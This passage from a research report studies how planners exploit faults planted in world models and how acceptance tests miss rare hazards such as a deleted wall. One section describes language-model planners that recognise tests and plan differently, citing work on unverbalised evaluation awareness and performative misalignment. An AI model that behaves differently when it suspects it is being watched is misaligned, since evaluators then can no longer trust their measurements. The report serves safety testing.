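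Some faults never show up in the test runs, however many the tester adds. In another of Aguilar Martín's simulations, a vehicle about to enter a sticky patch stays where it was, just outside, so no run that starts outside the patch reaches a position inside it. A program could be wrong about vehicles that start a step inside the patch and still match every such run. For planners that start outside, this program is an equivalent mutant and does no harm, because planning with it never leads into the patch either.

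Tightening the test's tolerance does not help catch a deleted hazard. Acceptance tests for continuous systems usually allow each prediction a small error, $\varepsilon$. Away from the wall, the mutant's error is exactly zero, which passes at any tolerance. At the wall, the error is usually far larger than any reasonable tolerance, so the test catches the mutant as soon as a run gets there. The test is limited by how rarely runs reach the wall.

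Aguilar Martín varied the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from one billionth to 0.3. In a sample of 2,000 random runs with the wall at 4, the share that revealed the missing wall was 13.85% for every tolerance up to 0.1 and 13.55% at 0.3. A looser tolerance misses only runs in which every contact with the wall is very gentle. A gentle contact requires the cart to be just short of the wall and moving at almost zero speed. The chance of each is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the share of runs missed is at most proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Tolerance matters much more for a small error present everywhere, such as slightly wrong drag.

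### Smooth and abrupt errors

A deleted wall is hard to find because its error is large in one place and zero elsewhere. Smooth models cannot differ in this way. A model has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing its input by a distance $s$ never changes its output by more than $Ls$. Take two models, $M$ and $M'$, that both have this property and whose predictions differ by $\eta$ at some point $z_0$, where a point consists of a state and an action. Moving a distance $s$ away from $z_0$ changes each prediction by at most $Ls$, so it reduces the difference between them by at most $2Ls$:

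$$\|M(z) - M'(z)\| \ge \eta - 2L\,\|z - z_0\|.$$

The right-hand side is larger than $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\|z - z_0\| < \frac{\eta - \varepsilon}{2L}.$$

The two models must therefore differ by more than the tolerance throughout a ball of this radius. Away from the wall, the cart's own dynamics have $L \approx 1.27$. If an equally smooth mutant is wrong by 0.5 at one point and the tolerance is 0.01, testing any state and push within about 0.19 of that point also reveals the fault.

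Confining a large error to a small region requires a large $L$. Aguilar Martín measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate, which makes the ball a cube with sides of length $(\eta-\varepsilon)/L$. The cart has three coordinates: position, speed and push. To fit an error of 1 into a volume of one millionth, the cube's sides can be at most 0.01 long, so $L$ has to be about 100. (Near the edge of the range of possible states and actions, part of the cube may fall outside, which reduces the required $L$ by up to half.)

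This limit doesn't apply to the wall because the wall's effect is abrupt. Of two carts in almost the same state, one can reach the wall and stop while the other falls just short and keeps its speed, so no finite $L$ covers both. A program can represent such a jump with a single branch. The limit still applies to a hazard that sets in continuously, such as a motor reaching its maximum force, because $L$ is then finite.

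The result concerns only the size of the region, and random runs may still seldom visit a large one. Some neural networks can also still have concentrated errors, because their $L$ can be very large. An experimenter can conclude that a small, isolated fault is a natural choice for a world model written as code but may be impossible in a model known to be smooth.

Smoothness also means that passing a test limits the error at points the test did not sample. If every point in a region is within $\rho$ of a tested point, two models with constant $L$ that agree within $\varepsilon$ at the tested points differ by at most $\varepsilon + 2L\rho$ anywhere in the region. For a region around the cart's starting point, Aguilar Martín calculated that 40 random runs achieve $\rho = 0.363$ with at least 95% probability. The deleted wall causes an error of 4.2. Two models could differ by that much in this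 region and still pass the test only if $L$ exceeded 5.77, which is more than four times the cart's own value.

This guarantee is strong, but it covers a region that the planner rarely queries. Aguilar Martín logged about 1.3 million queries by the planner that drives into the missing wall, and only 1.9% of them fell in a box around the starting point that contains the certified region. For the planner with the correct model, the share was 2.3%.

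### Stronger checks on the Beacon game

Testers can do better by choosing where to look. Aguilar Martín compared three ways of doing this in Beacon, a two-player game built so that random play almost never reaches the part that matters.

Each player in Beacon has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and knows only their own. The players take turns for eight rounds. On each turn, a player chooses between two moves, one of which is safe and the other of which loses the game at once. Which move is safe depends on the player's type and the number of moves they have already made. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, and a player who is right when the opponent is wrong wins. A single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it, so the guess is easy for a player who has followed the opponent's moves.

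A world model for Beacon includes a function that works out the opponent's possible types from their moves. In the faulty version, this function is correct until the final guess, when it reverses the answer. A planner using the faulty function lost all 1,200 test games against a planner using the correct one. When both planners used the correct function, every game was a draw.

Random players survive sixteen turns with probability $(1/2)^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,500. A test with 2,000 random games therefore misses the fault 97% of the time, and reducing the miss rate below 5% would take about 196,000 games. The other two checks found the fault with much less work.

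| Check | Mismatches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 random games | 0 of 8,156 | Accepts the faulty model |
| 1,999 random games and one by a trusted planner | 4 of 8,190 | Rejects it |
| Bounded adversarial search | 2 of 34, after 17 states | Rejects it |

One game was enough because the trusted planner used the correct model, so it always made safe moves and reached the final guess. In general, if a fraction $\lambda$ of $N$ test runs comes from a trusted planner and the model passes, then with 95% confidence that planner reaches the faulty part in at most $3/(\lambda N)$ of its runs. For 8,000 runs, half of them by the trusted planner, the limit is 0.075%. For a single trusted run it is 300%, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also covers only the planner that supplied the runs, because a different planner may reach other parts of the model.

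The same remedy could fail on the cart, because the planner with the correct model stays away from the wall, and the two models would not differ along its path. Testers could instead compare the models on every transition that the trusted planner considers, including those in plans it rejects because they hit the wall. They could also let the planner use the candidate model and then replay its plans in the reference model, where the cart would hit the wall in the first episode. A careful tester would use both methods, because replay alone would miss an imaginary wall in the candidate model. The planner would avoid that part of the track, so the replay would never reach it.

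The adversarial search explores the true game's possible moves without needing a planner. It always continues from the deepest position found so far, compares the two models' beliefs for both players at each position, and stops at the first mismatch. The search takes unusually little computation in Beacon because every unsafe move ends the game, so only one branch continues from each position. In most games the number of branches grows exponentially, and stopping early without finding a mismatch does not prove that there are none.

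Some games are small enough to check completely. Aguilar Martín compared a program for ordinary tic-tac-toe with the true rules over all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a planner. In a very simple form of poker, even random testing is enough. The game has only 12 situations in which a player must decide, and random play reaches the rarest in about 8% of games. The chance that 80 random games miss at least one of the 12 is at most 0.3%.

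### Planners that recognise a test

Unlike a search procedure that samples pushes for a cart, a language model used as the planner may detect that someone is testing it, because it reads the task and perhaps the simulator's code. It may then plan differently.

A planner can detect a planted fault without making the measurement unreliable. If it flags a missing wall at the end of a track, it might also flag a wall that a programmer forgot, so its caution would carry over to real use. The measurement is unreliable when the planner responds to signs of a test, such as an artificial task or traces of the edit, which a real modelling error would not have.

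Current models recognise many tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models distinguished records of tests from records of real use well above chance. It also reports results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When researchers asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the model mentioned a test without being asked fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. An experimenter who searched the planner's written reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

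Whether a model recognizes an evaluation may depend on the kind of task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports that a preview version of Opus 4.5, when placed in safety-research scenarios, occasionally suspected it was in a safety evaluation but was rarely certain.

Experimenters cannot yet tell from a model's internal activations whether it treated a particular prompt as a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time for each model. This shows only that the two kinds of prompt produce different activations.

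Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep the recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's activations, and none was reliable. The model produced the sign in 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice exam, but in at most 0.2% on two sets of tasks where it acted as an agent, which are closer to planning. When the instructions for those tasks stated that they were an evaluation, the rates rose only to 6.3% and 0.4%. The model probably left out the sign in many of the cases where it recognised a test there, so the low rates may be less reassuring than they look.

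It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Donnelly and colleagues' review, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing models' reasoning about being tested changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to open models and found at most small effects on their answers.

The effect on a mutation test could go either way. Suppose the planner recognises a fraction $p$ of runs as tests, and let $e_1$ be its exploitation rate in those runs and $e_0$ its rate in the others. The experimenter measures

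$$e = p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_0,$$

but the rate that matters for real use is $e_0$. If $e_0$ is 20%, $p$ is 45% and the planner is careful enough to avoid every exploit when it recognises a test, the measured rate is 11%, close to half the true one.

The measured rate would be biased upward if the planner looked for the fault because it guessed that researchers wanted to see one. In the example, the rate would be 38% if the planner exploited the fault in 60% of the runs it recognised. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that some apparent scheming by language models comes from this kind of guess about what researchers want. Its evidence does not rule out scheming, and according to the paper, current methods cannot separate the two explanations.

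A control copy with a harmless edit cannot correct either bias, because it contains no exploit for the planner to avoid or seek out, even though the planner may recognise the test just as often. Telling the planner that the task is real does not fully solve the problem either. When Baek and colleagues told models they were serving real users, the models still classed 15% to 55% of the interactions as evaluations. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. The rate was also 9 to 31 points higher for models that reason at length before answering than for versions of the same models that do not.

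To make a test harder to recognise, experimenters can take tasks from ordinary work, write them in the usual style and remove traces of the edit from the code. They can then repeat some runs, telling the planner explicitly that the task is a test. If the exploitation rate changes, recognition affects the planner's behaviour, and the direction of the change shows which way the original rate is likely to be biased. If the rate stays the same, the planner may behave the same way when it recognises a test, or it may have already recognised all of the original runs as tests.

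An ordinary search algorithm run on the same mutants is a useful comparison because it cannot recognise a test. If the search exploits a fault in most runs and the AI planner almost never does, the experimenter should find out why before treating the planner as safe. The planner may have understood the hazard, failed to find the exploit, or held back because the run looked like a test. Only understanding the hazard would protect people when the fault is real rather than planted.

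## Experiments with omitted rules, missing hazards and wrong dynamics

Aguilar Martín ran two studies that come close to a mutation test of a world model. Each involved deleting a known rule from a simulator, checking whether the usual acceptance test rejected the altered simulator, and measuring how a planner performed with it. One study uses a board game, and the other uses simple simulated machines such as the cart.

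Both are about code world models, which are ordinary programs that a language model writes and a classical planner uses to choose actions. For a board game, the program needs functions for the starting position, the legal moves, the result of each move and the final score. The planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates hundreds of games before each move and tries the moves that have done well so far more often. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín had a small language model write the simulator, and the planner using it won 29 of 30 games against the same language model choosing its own moves.

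### A missing tiebreak

A rule is dangerous to omit if it rarely matters in random games but often matters in games between good players. Aguilar Martín looked for such a rule by adding six rules to two games and comparing planners that knew each rule with planners that did not.

| Game | Added rule | Random games it decided | Effect of not knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Whoever fills the last space wins | 0% | None |
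| Connect Four | Four in a row at a corner is "poison" | 3% | Weak |
| Connect Four | Filling the top of the centre column wins | 12% | Strong |
| Connect Four | Three in a vertical row in the centre wins | 23% | Strong |
| Connect Four | A two-by-two square wins | 38% | Strong |
| army5x5a | An infantry breakthrough wins | 75% | Strong |

None of the six rules was both rare and important. In Connect Four, random players fairly often reach whatever a planner can force. Every rule with a strong effect decided at least 12% of random games, so a test with 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time.

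The other game, army5x5a, offered a better opportunity. It is a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. In one measurement, 43% of games between competent players reached the 100-move limit without a result, compared with 3% to 5% of random games. Aguilar Martín therefore added a tiebreak that gives a game at the limit to the player with more pieces. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%). Aguilar Martín says it decides about half of competent games, but that may be too high, because it can only decide games that reach the limit, and in another measurement only 28% of competent games did.

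To isolate the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a copy of the game without the tiebreak. A planner using this copy played 2,400 games against a planner using the full rules, with 600 simulated games per move on each side. Two planners with the full rules played another 2,400 games as a baseline. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner without the tiebreak had a win rate of 0.404, compared with 0.495 in the baseline. The difference was 0.091, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117 across the 20 random seeds. For individual seeds, it ranged from 0 to 0.19.

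The model causes this moderate loss while being wrong in fewer than 1% of the states its planner visits. Averaging over states hides the fault because the few states the model gets wrong decide games.

The fault also arose when a language model wrote the program. Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 mini the rules without the tiebreak and 20 different samples of random games. In ten of the samples, the tiebreak decided at least one game, and none of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Nine of the other ten passed, and the tenth failed because it got the ordinary rules wrong. Planners using the nine accepted programs had a win rate of 0.345, which was 0.154 below the fair comparison. This loss was larger than with the hand-written copy, probably because the programs contained other mistakes. When the description included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed, and the loss was 0.024.

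A fault can become harder to find without becoming less harmful, so a tester cannot estimate its harm from how rarely random testing triggers it. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, but the share of competent games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend.

### Deleted hazards

The cart study separates rarity from harm even more clearly. Its main planner uses random shooting. At every step it simulates about 200 sequences of pushes for 40 steps each, then carries out the first push of the best sequence. Aguilar Martín placed the wall at seven positions, where the share of random runs that hit it ranged from 32% down to 0.24%, and each time deleted the branch for the wall from the planner's model.

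The cart ended up stuck against the wall in all 20 episodes at every position. It earned almost nothing, compared with 17.77 with the correct model, except at the farthest position, where it earned 0.94 because the edge of the large reward reached past the wall.

Replanning at each step does not help the planner because nothing corrects the model. From the start, the mutant predicts a return of 8.31 over the next 40 steps for pushing right and 5.70 for pushing left. When the cart reaches the wall, the mutant still predicts that the cart can move through it, so the planner keeps pushing right until the episode ends.

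Aguilar Martín repeated the experiment with two other systems. In one, a motor swings a pendulum that has a hard stop on one side. The planner earned 20.08 with the correct model. With the stop deleted from the model, it earned between 0.01 and 1.23, depending on the angle of the stop, and the pendulum hit the stop in every episode. In the other system, a vehicle on a flat surface accelerates in whatever direction the planner chooses. Two sticky circular patches lie between its starting point and a large reward, and the vehicle stops if it tries to enter one. With the correct model, it earned between 17.7 and 20.9 on average. With both patches deleted from the model, it got stuck at the edge of a patch and earned nothing in all nine layouts.

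The exploitation rate of 100% partly results from the design. In all three systems, the large reward lies behind the hazard, so deleting the hazard makes the worst plan look like the best one. The planner's candidates also always include pushing as hard as possible in one direction for the whole horizon, which drives the cart into the wall. The experiments show that a planner can reliably find a missing hazard, but they do not estimate how often missing hazards in real models lie in front of a large reward.

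### Comparing kinds of fault

Aguilar Martín also planted several kinds of fault in the cart's model and ran 300 acceptance tests on each mutant. Each test used 40 random runs and allowed an error of up to 0.01 in any prediction. In the table, "smooth slowdown" means the mutant omits a stretch of extra drag near position 4 in the true system. The cost is the normalised lost return defined earlier, where 1 means the planner did no better than random pushes.

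| Fault in the model | Random runs that reveal it | Acceptance tests passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag wrong by 3% | 0.01% | 99.7% | 0 |
| Drag doubled | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mild smooth slowdown omitted | 18.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Strong smooth slowdown omitted | 20.2% | 0% | −0.745 |
| Wall at 4 deleted | 13.5% | 0.3% | 1.03 |
| Wall at 8 deleted | 1.0% | 66.7% | 1.03 |

Deleting the wall at 8 was the only change that usually passed the tests and ruined the planner's performance. Deleting the wall at 4 did just as much damage when the planner used the model, but nearly every test caught it. The 3% error in drag usually passed too, but did no harm. An acceptance rate alone would have made this error look more worrying than a missing wall.

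Omitting the smooth slowdown was harmless because a cart can coast through extra drag but can't get past a wall. Rarity doesn't explain the difference, since the slowdown was about as easy to detect as the wall at 4. Omitting the strong version of the slowdown even helped, because the planner that accounted for it was too pessimistic.

The zeros for drag don't show that wrong dynamics are generally safe. The cart's rewards cover broad areas at either end of the track, so it doesn't have to stop at an exact spot. Aguilar Martín chose broad areas because random shooting was bad at precise braking. In the earlier braking example, raising the assumed minimum deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s² caused a crash. The same error in drag could be dangerous in a task with a narrow safety margin.

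### A planner that does not find the fault

Whether a planner exploits a fault can depend heavily on how it searches. Aguilar Martín gave the same faulty models to the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples candidate plans around the best ones so far. On the cart, its return was exactly the same with and without the wall in its model, at all five wall positions tested. The loss in return ranged from −0.02 to 0.03 on the pendulum and was also close to zero on the vehicle with patches.

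The planner did so well because its search seldom reached the faulty part of the model, which still predicted a large reward behind the wall. With the wall at 4, about 25% of the paths that random shooting simulated went past the wall's position, compared with 0.6% for the cross-entropy method. With the wall at 8, the figures were 7.7% and about 0.001%.

A low exploitation rate from this planner is therefore poor evidence that the model is sound. The same local search could also make it miss a real reward that is far away. On the pendulum, it earned only about 15 to 16 with the correct model, whereas random shooting earned 20. The same planner with more samples, or a better planner, might exploit the fault. Tian and colleagues' door task also showed that the cross-entropy method isn't safe in general.

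A planner can also hit a hazard often while losing little return. When the pendulum's nearest stop was deleted from the planner's model, the cross-entropy method made the pendulum hit the stop in 70% of episodes but lost almost no reward. To measure how much the fault contributed, an experimenter would also need to know how often the same planner hits the stop when its model is correct.

### Fencing off the fault after a collision

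Aguilar Martín tried a repair that changes the planner but not the model. After every real step, the planner compares the result with the model's prediction. If they differ, it puts a "fence" at the position the model wrongly predicted. From then on, it cuts off any simulated path that comes too close to a fence and counts only the reward collected before that point. If two plans score equally, it prefers the one farther from the nearest fence. Until a prediction fails, the planner behaves exactly as before.

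A single collision was enough on both the cart and the pendulum. The cart can reach the large reward only by passing the fence, so one fence removes every plan that depends on the wall being missing from the model. The remaining cost comes from the steps before the first collision. With the wall at 2, the cart hit it after about 12 of the 80 steps, and the cost fell from 1.03 to 0.29. With the wall at 10, the cart hit it after about 29 steps, and the cost fell only from 0.98 to 0.81.

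Fences worked less well for the vehicle because a path can go around a single point on a surface. The table gives the results for three layouts.

| Position of the patches | Cost without fences | Cost with fences | Episodes that ended stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0 of 20 |
| Middle | 1.01 | 0.54 | 2 of 20 |
| Farthest | 1.01 | 0.86 | 7 of 20 |

The failures came from the rule for breaking ties. When the vehicle is right beside a fence, the planner cuts off every candidate path at its first step, so all the candidates get the same reward and the planner can rank them only by their distance from the fence. Driving through the patch can increase that distance as much as driving around it. In one episode, the planner placed 24 fences at exactly the same point while the vehicle stayed stuck. Aguilar Martín suggests also recording which direction leads away from the patch,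 but did not test this.

Even where the method works, it can locate the model's error only after one collision, so, like a runtime monitor, it acts too late if that collision is the harm to be prevented.

### When a language model writes the simulator

In the experiments above, Aguilar Martín deleted the hazards by hand. In another set, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the simulators. Both models received the equations of motion and 40 random runs, but the description left out the wall. The acceptance test used the same 40 runs and allowed almost no error.

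With the wall at 8, ten of the first 20 samples contained no contact with it. Both models wrote a program without a wall for each of these ten samples. All 20 programs passed, and with each one the planner drove the cart into the wall and left it there. The same happened with the larger model on ten more samples without contact. On the pendulum, all 15 distinct samples that missed the stop also led to programs that passed and that the planner exploited.

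Models other than language models can fail in the same way. Aguilar Martín fitted an ordinary linear regression to a sample without the wall. The regression matched the cart's motion almost to machine precision and passed the test, but it predicted that the cart would go straight through the wall.

When the sample did include the hazard, the language models usually worked out the rule, writing an exact program in 105 of 111 attempts, sometimes from only a few contacts. A typical program set the position to 8 and the speed to 0 whenever the next position would be 8 or more. Of the six failures, two were rules that applied only to approaches like the ones in the sample, and the acceptance test rejected both. The other four were the pendulum programs with an imaginary second stop, described earlier. Many attempts shared the same samples, so 105 of 111 overstates the independent evidence. Counting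 each sample once per system, all attempts succeeded for 50 of 56 samples, or 89%, with a 95% interval of 78% to 96%.

The linear regression could not use the contacts in the same way. With four contacts among 3,200 recorded steps, its largest error away from the wall rose from about $10^{-14}$ to 0.012. It then failed the acceptance test and still predicted motion through the wall. The regression could not represent a sudden stop, so it spread the error over all its predictions. When Aguilar Martín supplied the correct motion and fitted only the position of a threshold, three contacts were enough to find the wall exactly.

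The language models succeeded on the cart but not on the board game. In one experiment, each attempt started with 200 random games and received new ones after every failed check. Each of the two models produced 20 programs, and all of them still lacked the tiebreak rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut off before they showed the correct result. He fixed this and repeated the experiment 12 times, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule. Nine of them were correct except for the tiebreak.

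Neither model learned the tiebreak even from 54 real examples. Artificial examples made the results worse, and the larger model's program was correct on only 0.4% of the sampled moves. But when the description stated the rule, the smaller model wrote it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models were translating rules into code rather than inferring them, and suggests that a sudden jump in a number is easier to learn from data than a symbolic rule in a game.

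The shape of the hazard also mattered. None of 156 programs recovered the rule for a patch on a flat surface, although their samples included contact with it. About half of the programs in the main experiment replaced the circular patch with a straight boundary. Aguilar Martín tried square patches, more detailed instructions and three times as many rounds of correction, without success.

The data often contained enough information to locate the nearer patch. The larger model found the radius exactly in all 20 attempts when Aguilar Martín told it that the patches were circles and where their centres were, but it succeeded in none when given only that they were circles. A standard least-squares fit to the same data, also assuming a circular patch, found the nearer patch's centre and radius to within a tenth of the radius in 12 of 20 samples. When the contacts were spread more widely around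 the patch, the fit succeeded on all 20 samples and the language model still succeeded on none. Newer models may do better.

The programs that failed to learn the rule were usually not dangerous, because the acceptance test rejected them. In the main experiment with patches, only four of 80 programs passed, the four whose samples contained no contact with either patch. The planner exploited all four, but the test would have rejected them on a fresh sample of 40 runs. Programs whose samples showed no sign of a hazard are a greater safety concern, and half of the samples from the cart were of this kind.

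### Planted faults in a navigation model

Planting faults in a world model is not enough to measure exploitation. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026) planted 14 faults in the inputs of a model that predicts a robot's future camera images from its past images and movements. The faults changed how a program encoded the movements before passing them to the model. One fault delayed the movements by a step, and another reversed their sign.

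All 14 faults made the predicted images less accurate, as measured by DreamSim, a learned score of how different two images look. The delay raised the error by only 0.006, while reversing the sign raised it by 0.513. For comparison, the average error with correctly encoded movements was 0.139 in the main test. The researchers also built a tool that compares the encoding used in evaluation with the one used in training, and it recovered the correct inputs for all 14 faults.

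A planner using the model through one of these faulty encodings would in effect be using wrong dynamics. With a reversed sign, for instance, the model would predict backward movement for a forward command. But Apon and colleagues did not have a planner search for plans that looked good because of a fault, so they report no exploitation rates. The fault with the largest prediction error would not necessarily be the most dangerous. An engineer would probably notice a reversed sign at once, but might miss a one-step delay that could cause a collision when the robot has little room.

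Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of whether a model is correct. In a small test on a driving model, doubling the commanded distance made the predicted images slightly more accurate. Correcting three real encoding mistakes in the navigation model's published evaluation code cut the model's average image error by 42%, but tests in simulated buildings showed no measurable improvement in how well it followed commands or chose routes to a goal.

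Those three mistakes also interacted. Correcting only one of them, a constant missing from most of the inputs, made the predictions worse than leaving all three in place. The most damaging mistake increased the error more when introduced alone than all three did together. This is another reason to plant only one fault in each mutant.

### What remains untested

Aguilar Martín designed the cart, the pendulum and the vehicle around the effect under study. These systems show how a planner can exploit a missing hazard, but not how often hazards are missing from simulators that other people built for other purposes. The experiments also cover few distinct faults. Moving the same wall to seven positions tests how the result depends on rarity, but covers only one kind of mistake. Neither study tried a loosened safety limit or an uncertainty range that is too narrow.

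The three systems are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Aguilar Martín tested noisy measurements with the wall at 4. Noise of up to 0.1 did not make the acceptance test miss the deleted wall more often, but with noise of up to 1, the test accepted the faulty model in 32 of 200 samples. Random disturbances to the motion remain untested, as does planning with noisy measurements.

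The experiments also tested few planners. The board game used tree search, and the other systems used random shooting and one configuration of the cross-entropy method. Results with these two planners ranged from total loss to no loss on the same mutants, so adding a third could easily change the overall findings. No language model acted as the planner in the main comparisons, so the results do not show whether an AI system that can read the simulator's code would notice the missing wall.

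Most importantly for the gatekeeper designs, the three studies accepted world models by sampling. None of them planted a set of faults in a formally verified model and counted how often planners exploited them. Fulton and Platzer's car model would be a good one to start with. An experimenter could change the braking rate, disturbance range and reaction time one at a time, have a planner look for the fastest route that the verifier approves in the changed model, and then verify that route in the original model.

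The detection rates in such an experiment could differ greatly from those for the cart, because repeating the proof would not reveal a deleted obstacle, even one that every random run would hit.

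## Whether planted faults resemble real errors

A mutation test shows what planners do with errors that the experimenter chose. The errors that could hurt someone are the unknown ones still in the reference model. Drawing conclusions about them from the test requires two premises. The resemblance premise is that the planted faults resemble the unknown errors in the ways that determine whether a planner exploits them. The prediction premise is that a planner's record on the planted faults predicts its record on the unknown errors.

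A planted fault has to roughly match real errors in how likely it is to pass the checks, how likely it is to make an unsafe plan look safe and attractive, and how easily the planner's search can reach it. It does not have to look like a real error in the code. The planner searches the same program whether the programmer forgot a wall or never knew about it.

Even a perfect copy of a real error would not guarantee that the prediction premise holds. A language model may plan differently because it recognises the test, or the planner in real use may search for much longer than the one in the experiment.

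No study seems to have tested either premise directly for planners and world models. The nearest evidence comes from software, where researchers have compared mutants with real bugs made by programmers.

### Mutants and real bugs

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real bugs and hand-planted bugs. The real bugs all came from one program, the European Space Agency's Space, in which people had corrected 38 bugs during testing and use. The hand-planted bugs were in seven smaller programs, the Siemens suite. For each program, the researchers drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests. On Space, the average set detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real bugs. On the Siemens programs, the sets detected mutants more often than hand-planted bugs, by 6 to 34 percentage points.

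The hand-planted bugs also seemed harder to find than real ones. On average, 14% of the available tests detected a given real bug in Space, but only 3.5% detected a given hand-planted bug in the Siemens programs. Ten people had written the Siemens bugs, mostly without seeing each other's work, and had tried to make them realistic. The suite's creators then threw out 38% of the bugs because at least 350 tests detected them, and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. This filtering is part of the reason the remaining bugs were hard to find. The comparison also rests on a single program with real bugs, which was much larger than the others.

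Automatically planted faults can have the opposite problem and be easier to find than real ones. Security researchers use fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, and they compare fuzzers on programs with known bugs. Planted bugs are attractive for this because they are plentiful and come with a known trigger. But *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt et al., 2021) found that fuzzers discovered them much more easily than real bugs, possibly because the planted bugs lay closer to the paths that fuzzers already explore. The Magma benchmark instead restores real bugs that developers had fixed.

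Similar detection rates do not show that any mutant behaves like a particular bug. Just, Jalali and colleagues, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), looked for this link in 357 real bugs from five Java programs. They had at least one test that exposed each bug, and they checked whether adding that test to the existing ones killed any more mutants. If it did, they called the bug coupled to those mutants, because a tester trying to kill them might have written a test that also exposed the bug. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to mutants. Some of this coupling arose because the new test ran more of the program. Of the tests that reached new statements, 94% killed extra mutants, compared with 59% of the tests that reached none.

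Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023). They called a mutant strongly coupled to a bug if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. They generated 32,002 mutants on lines that programmers had changed to fix 144 real bugs. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled, and 74 of the bugs (51%) had at least one such mutant. Even a fault planted on the right line usually behaves differently from the real error there, so an experimenter should not assume that each mutant represents a real error.

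*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) compared mutants with real bugs at Google, using 1,502 high-priority bugs and almost 400,000 mutants. For about 70% of the bugs, Google's tool would have reported a surviving mutant in the code change that introduced the bug, and the tests that came with the fix killed that mutant. The paper used a larger set of almost 15 million mutants only to study developers, who wrote more and better tests when they regularly saw surviving mutants.

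Both groups also looked at the bugs without coupled mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could have covered 32 of their 95, but they saw no suitable operator for the other 63. Petrović and colleagues inspected a random 50 of theirs and saw no suitable operator for 23, which suggests that roughly 14% of all the bugs in their study were of this kind. The table lists the 63 from the Java programs, with invented examples of similar errors in a world model.

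| Kind of real bug | Number | Possible counterpart in a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | A friction law that fails on wet roads |
| Code that should not be there | 7 | An imaginary obstacle |
| Call to a similar but wrong function | 5 | Average braking in place of minimum braking |
| A shared check missing in one place | 4 | One of several sensors can never fail |
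| Numerical error | 4 | A very small distance rounds to zero |
| Misuse of a library | 3 | A physics engine run with too long a time step |
| One specific wrong value | 3 | The wrong grip for one road surface |

More than half of these errors were wrong algorithms. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether an algorithm is implemented correctly, but not whether it is the correct algorithm. This is a serious limitation for world models, because a modeller can correctly implement a mistaken theory of tyre friction, and small changes to that code will probably not resemble the mistake.

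### Whether results on mutants predict results on real bugs

Just and colleagues also compared whole test suites and found that automatically generated suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real bugs. The correlation was usually moderate or strong. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more bugs simply because it contains more tests. On large C and Java programs with real bugs, they found only weak correlations once they controlled for suite size. Less than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, and the rest added noise to the scores.

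Even so, the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size. Mutants can therefore be a good guide for improving tests, even though a moderate difference in mutation score is weak evidence that one suite finds more bugs than another.

Search effort could mislead experimenters in the same way as suite size. A planner that searches longer may exploit more planted faults and more real errors, so the two rates could rise together across planners even if the planted faults were poor substitutes for real errors. Experimenters should compare planners at equal search effort or report the effort beside the result. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) similarly reports kills per test as well as total kills, because the test suites it compares differ greatly in size, with 4 tests against 81 for one program module.

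The effect of suite size may depend on who writes the tests. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison with over 100,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. They found little evidence that size explained the correlations. When the models had seen correct code, mutation scores were useful for comparing different models' tests.

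Mutation analysis did not apply when the code already contained the bug, because it requires tests that pass on the original program and so excludes the tests that would expose the bug. A mutation test of a world model has the same limitation, because it treats the reference model as the truth. If the reference model lacks a hazard, so does every mutant. A plan that runs into this hazard passes in both models, and the experimenter counts it as safe. The experiment measures only how planners exploit the planted errors.

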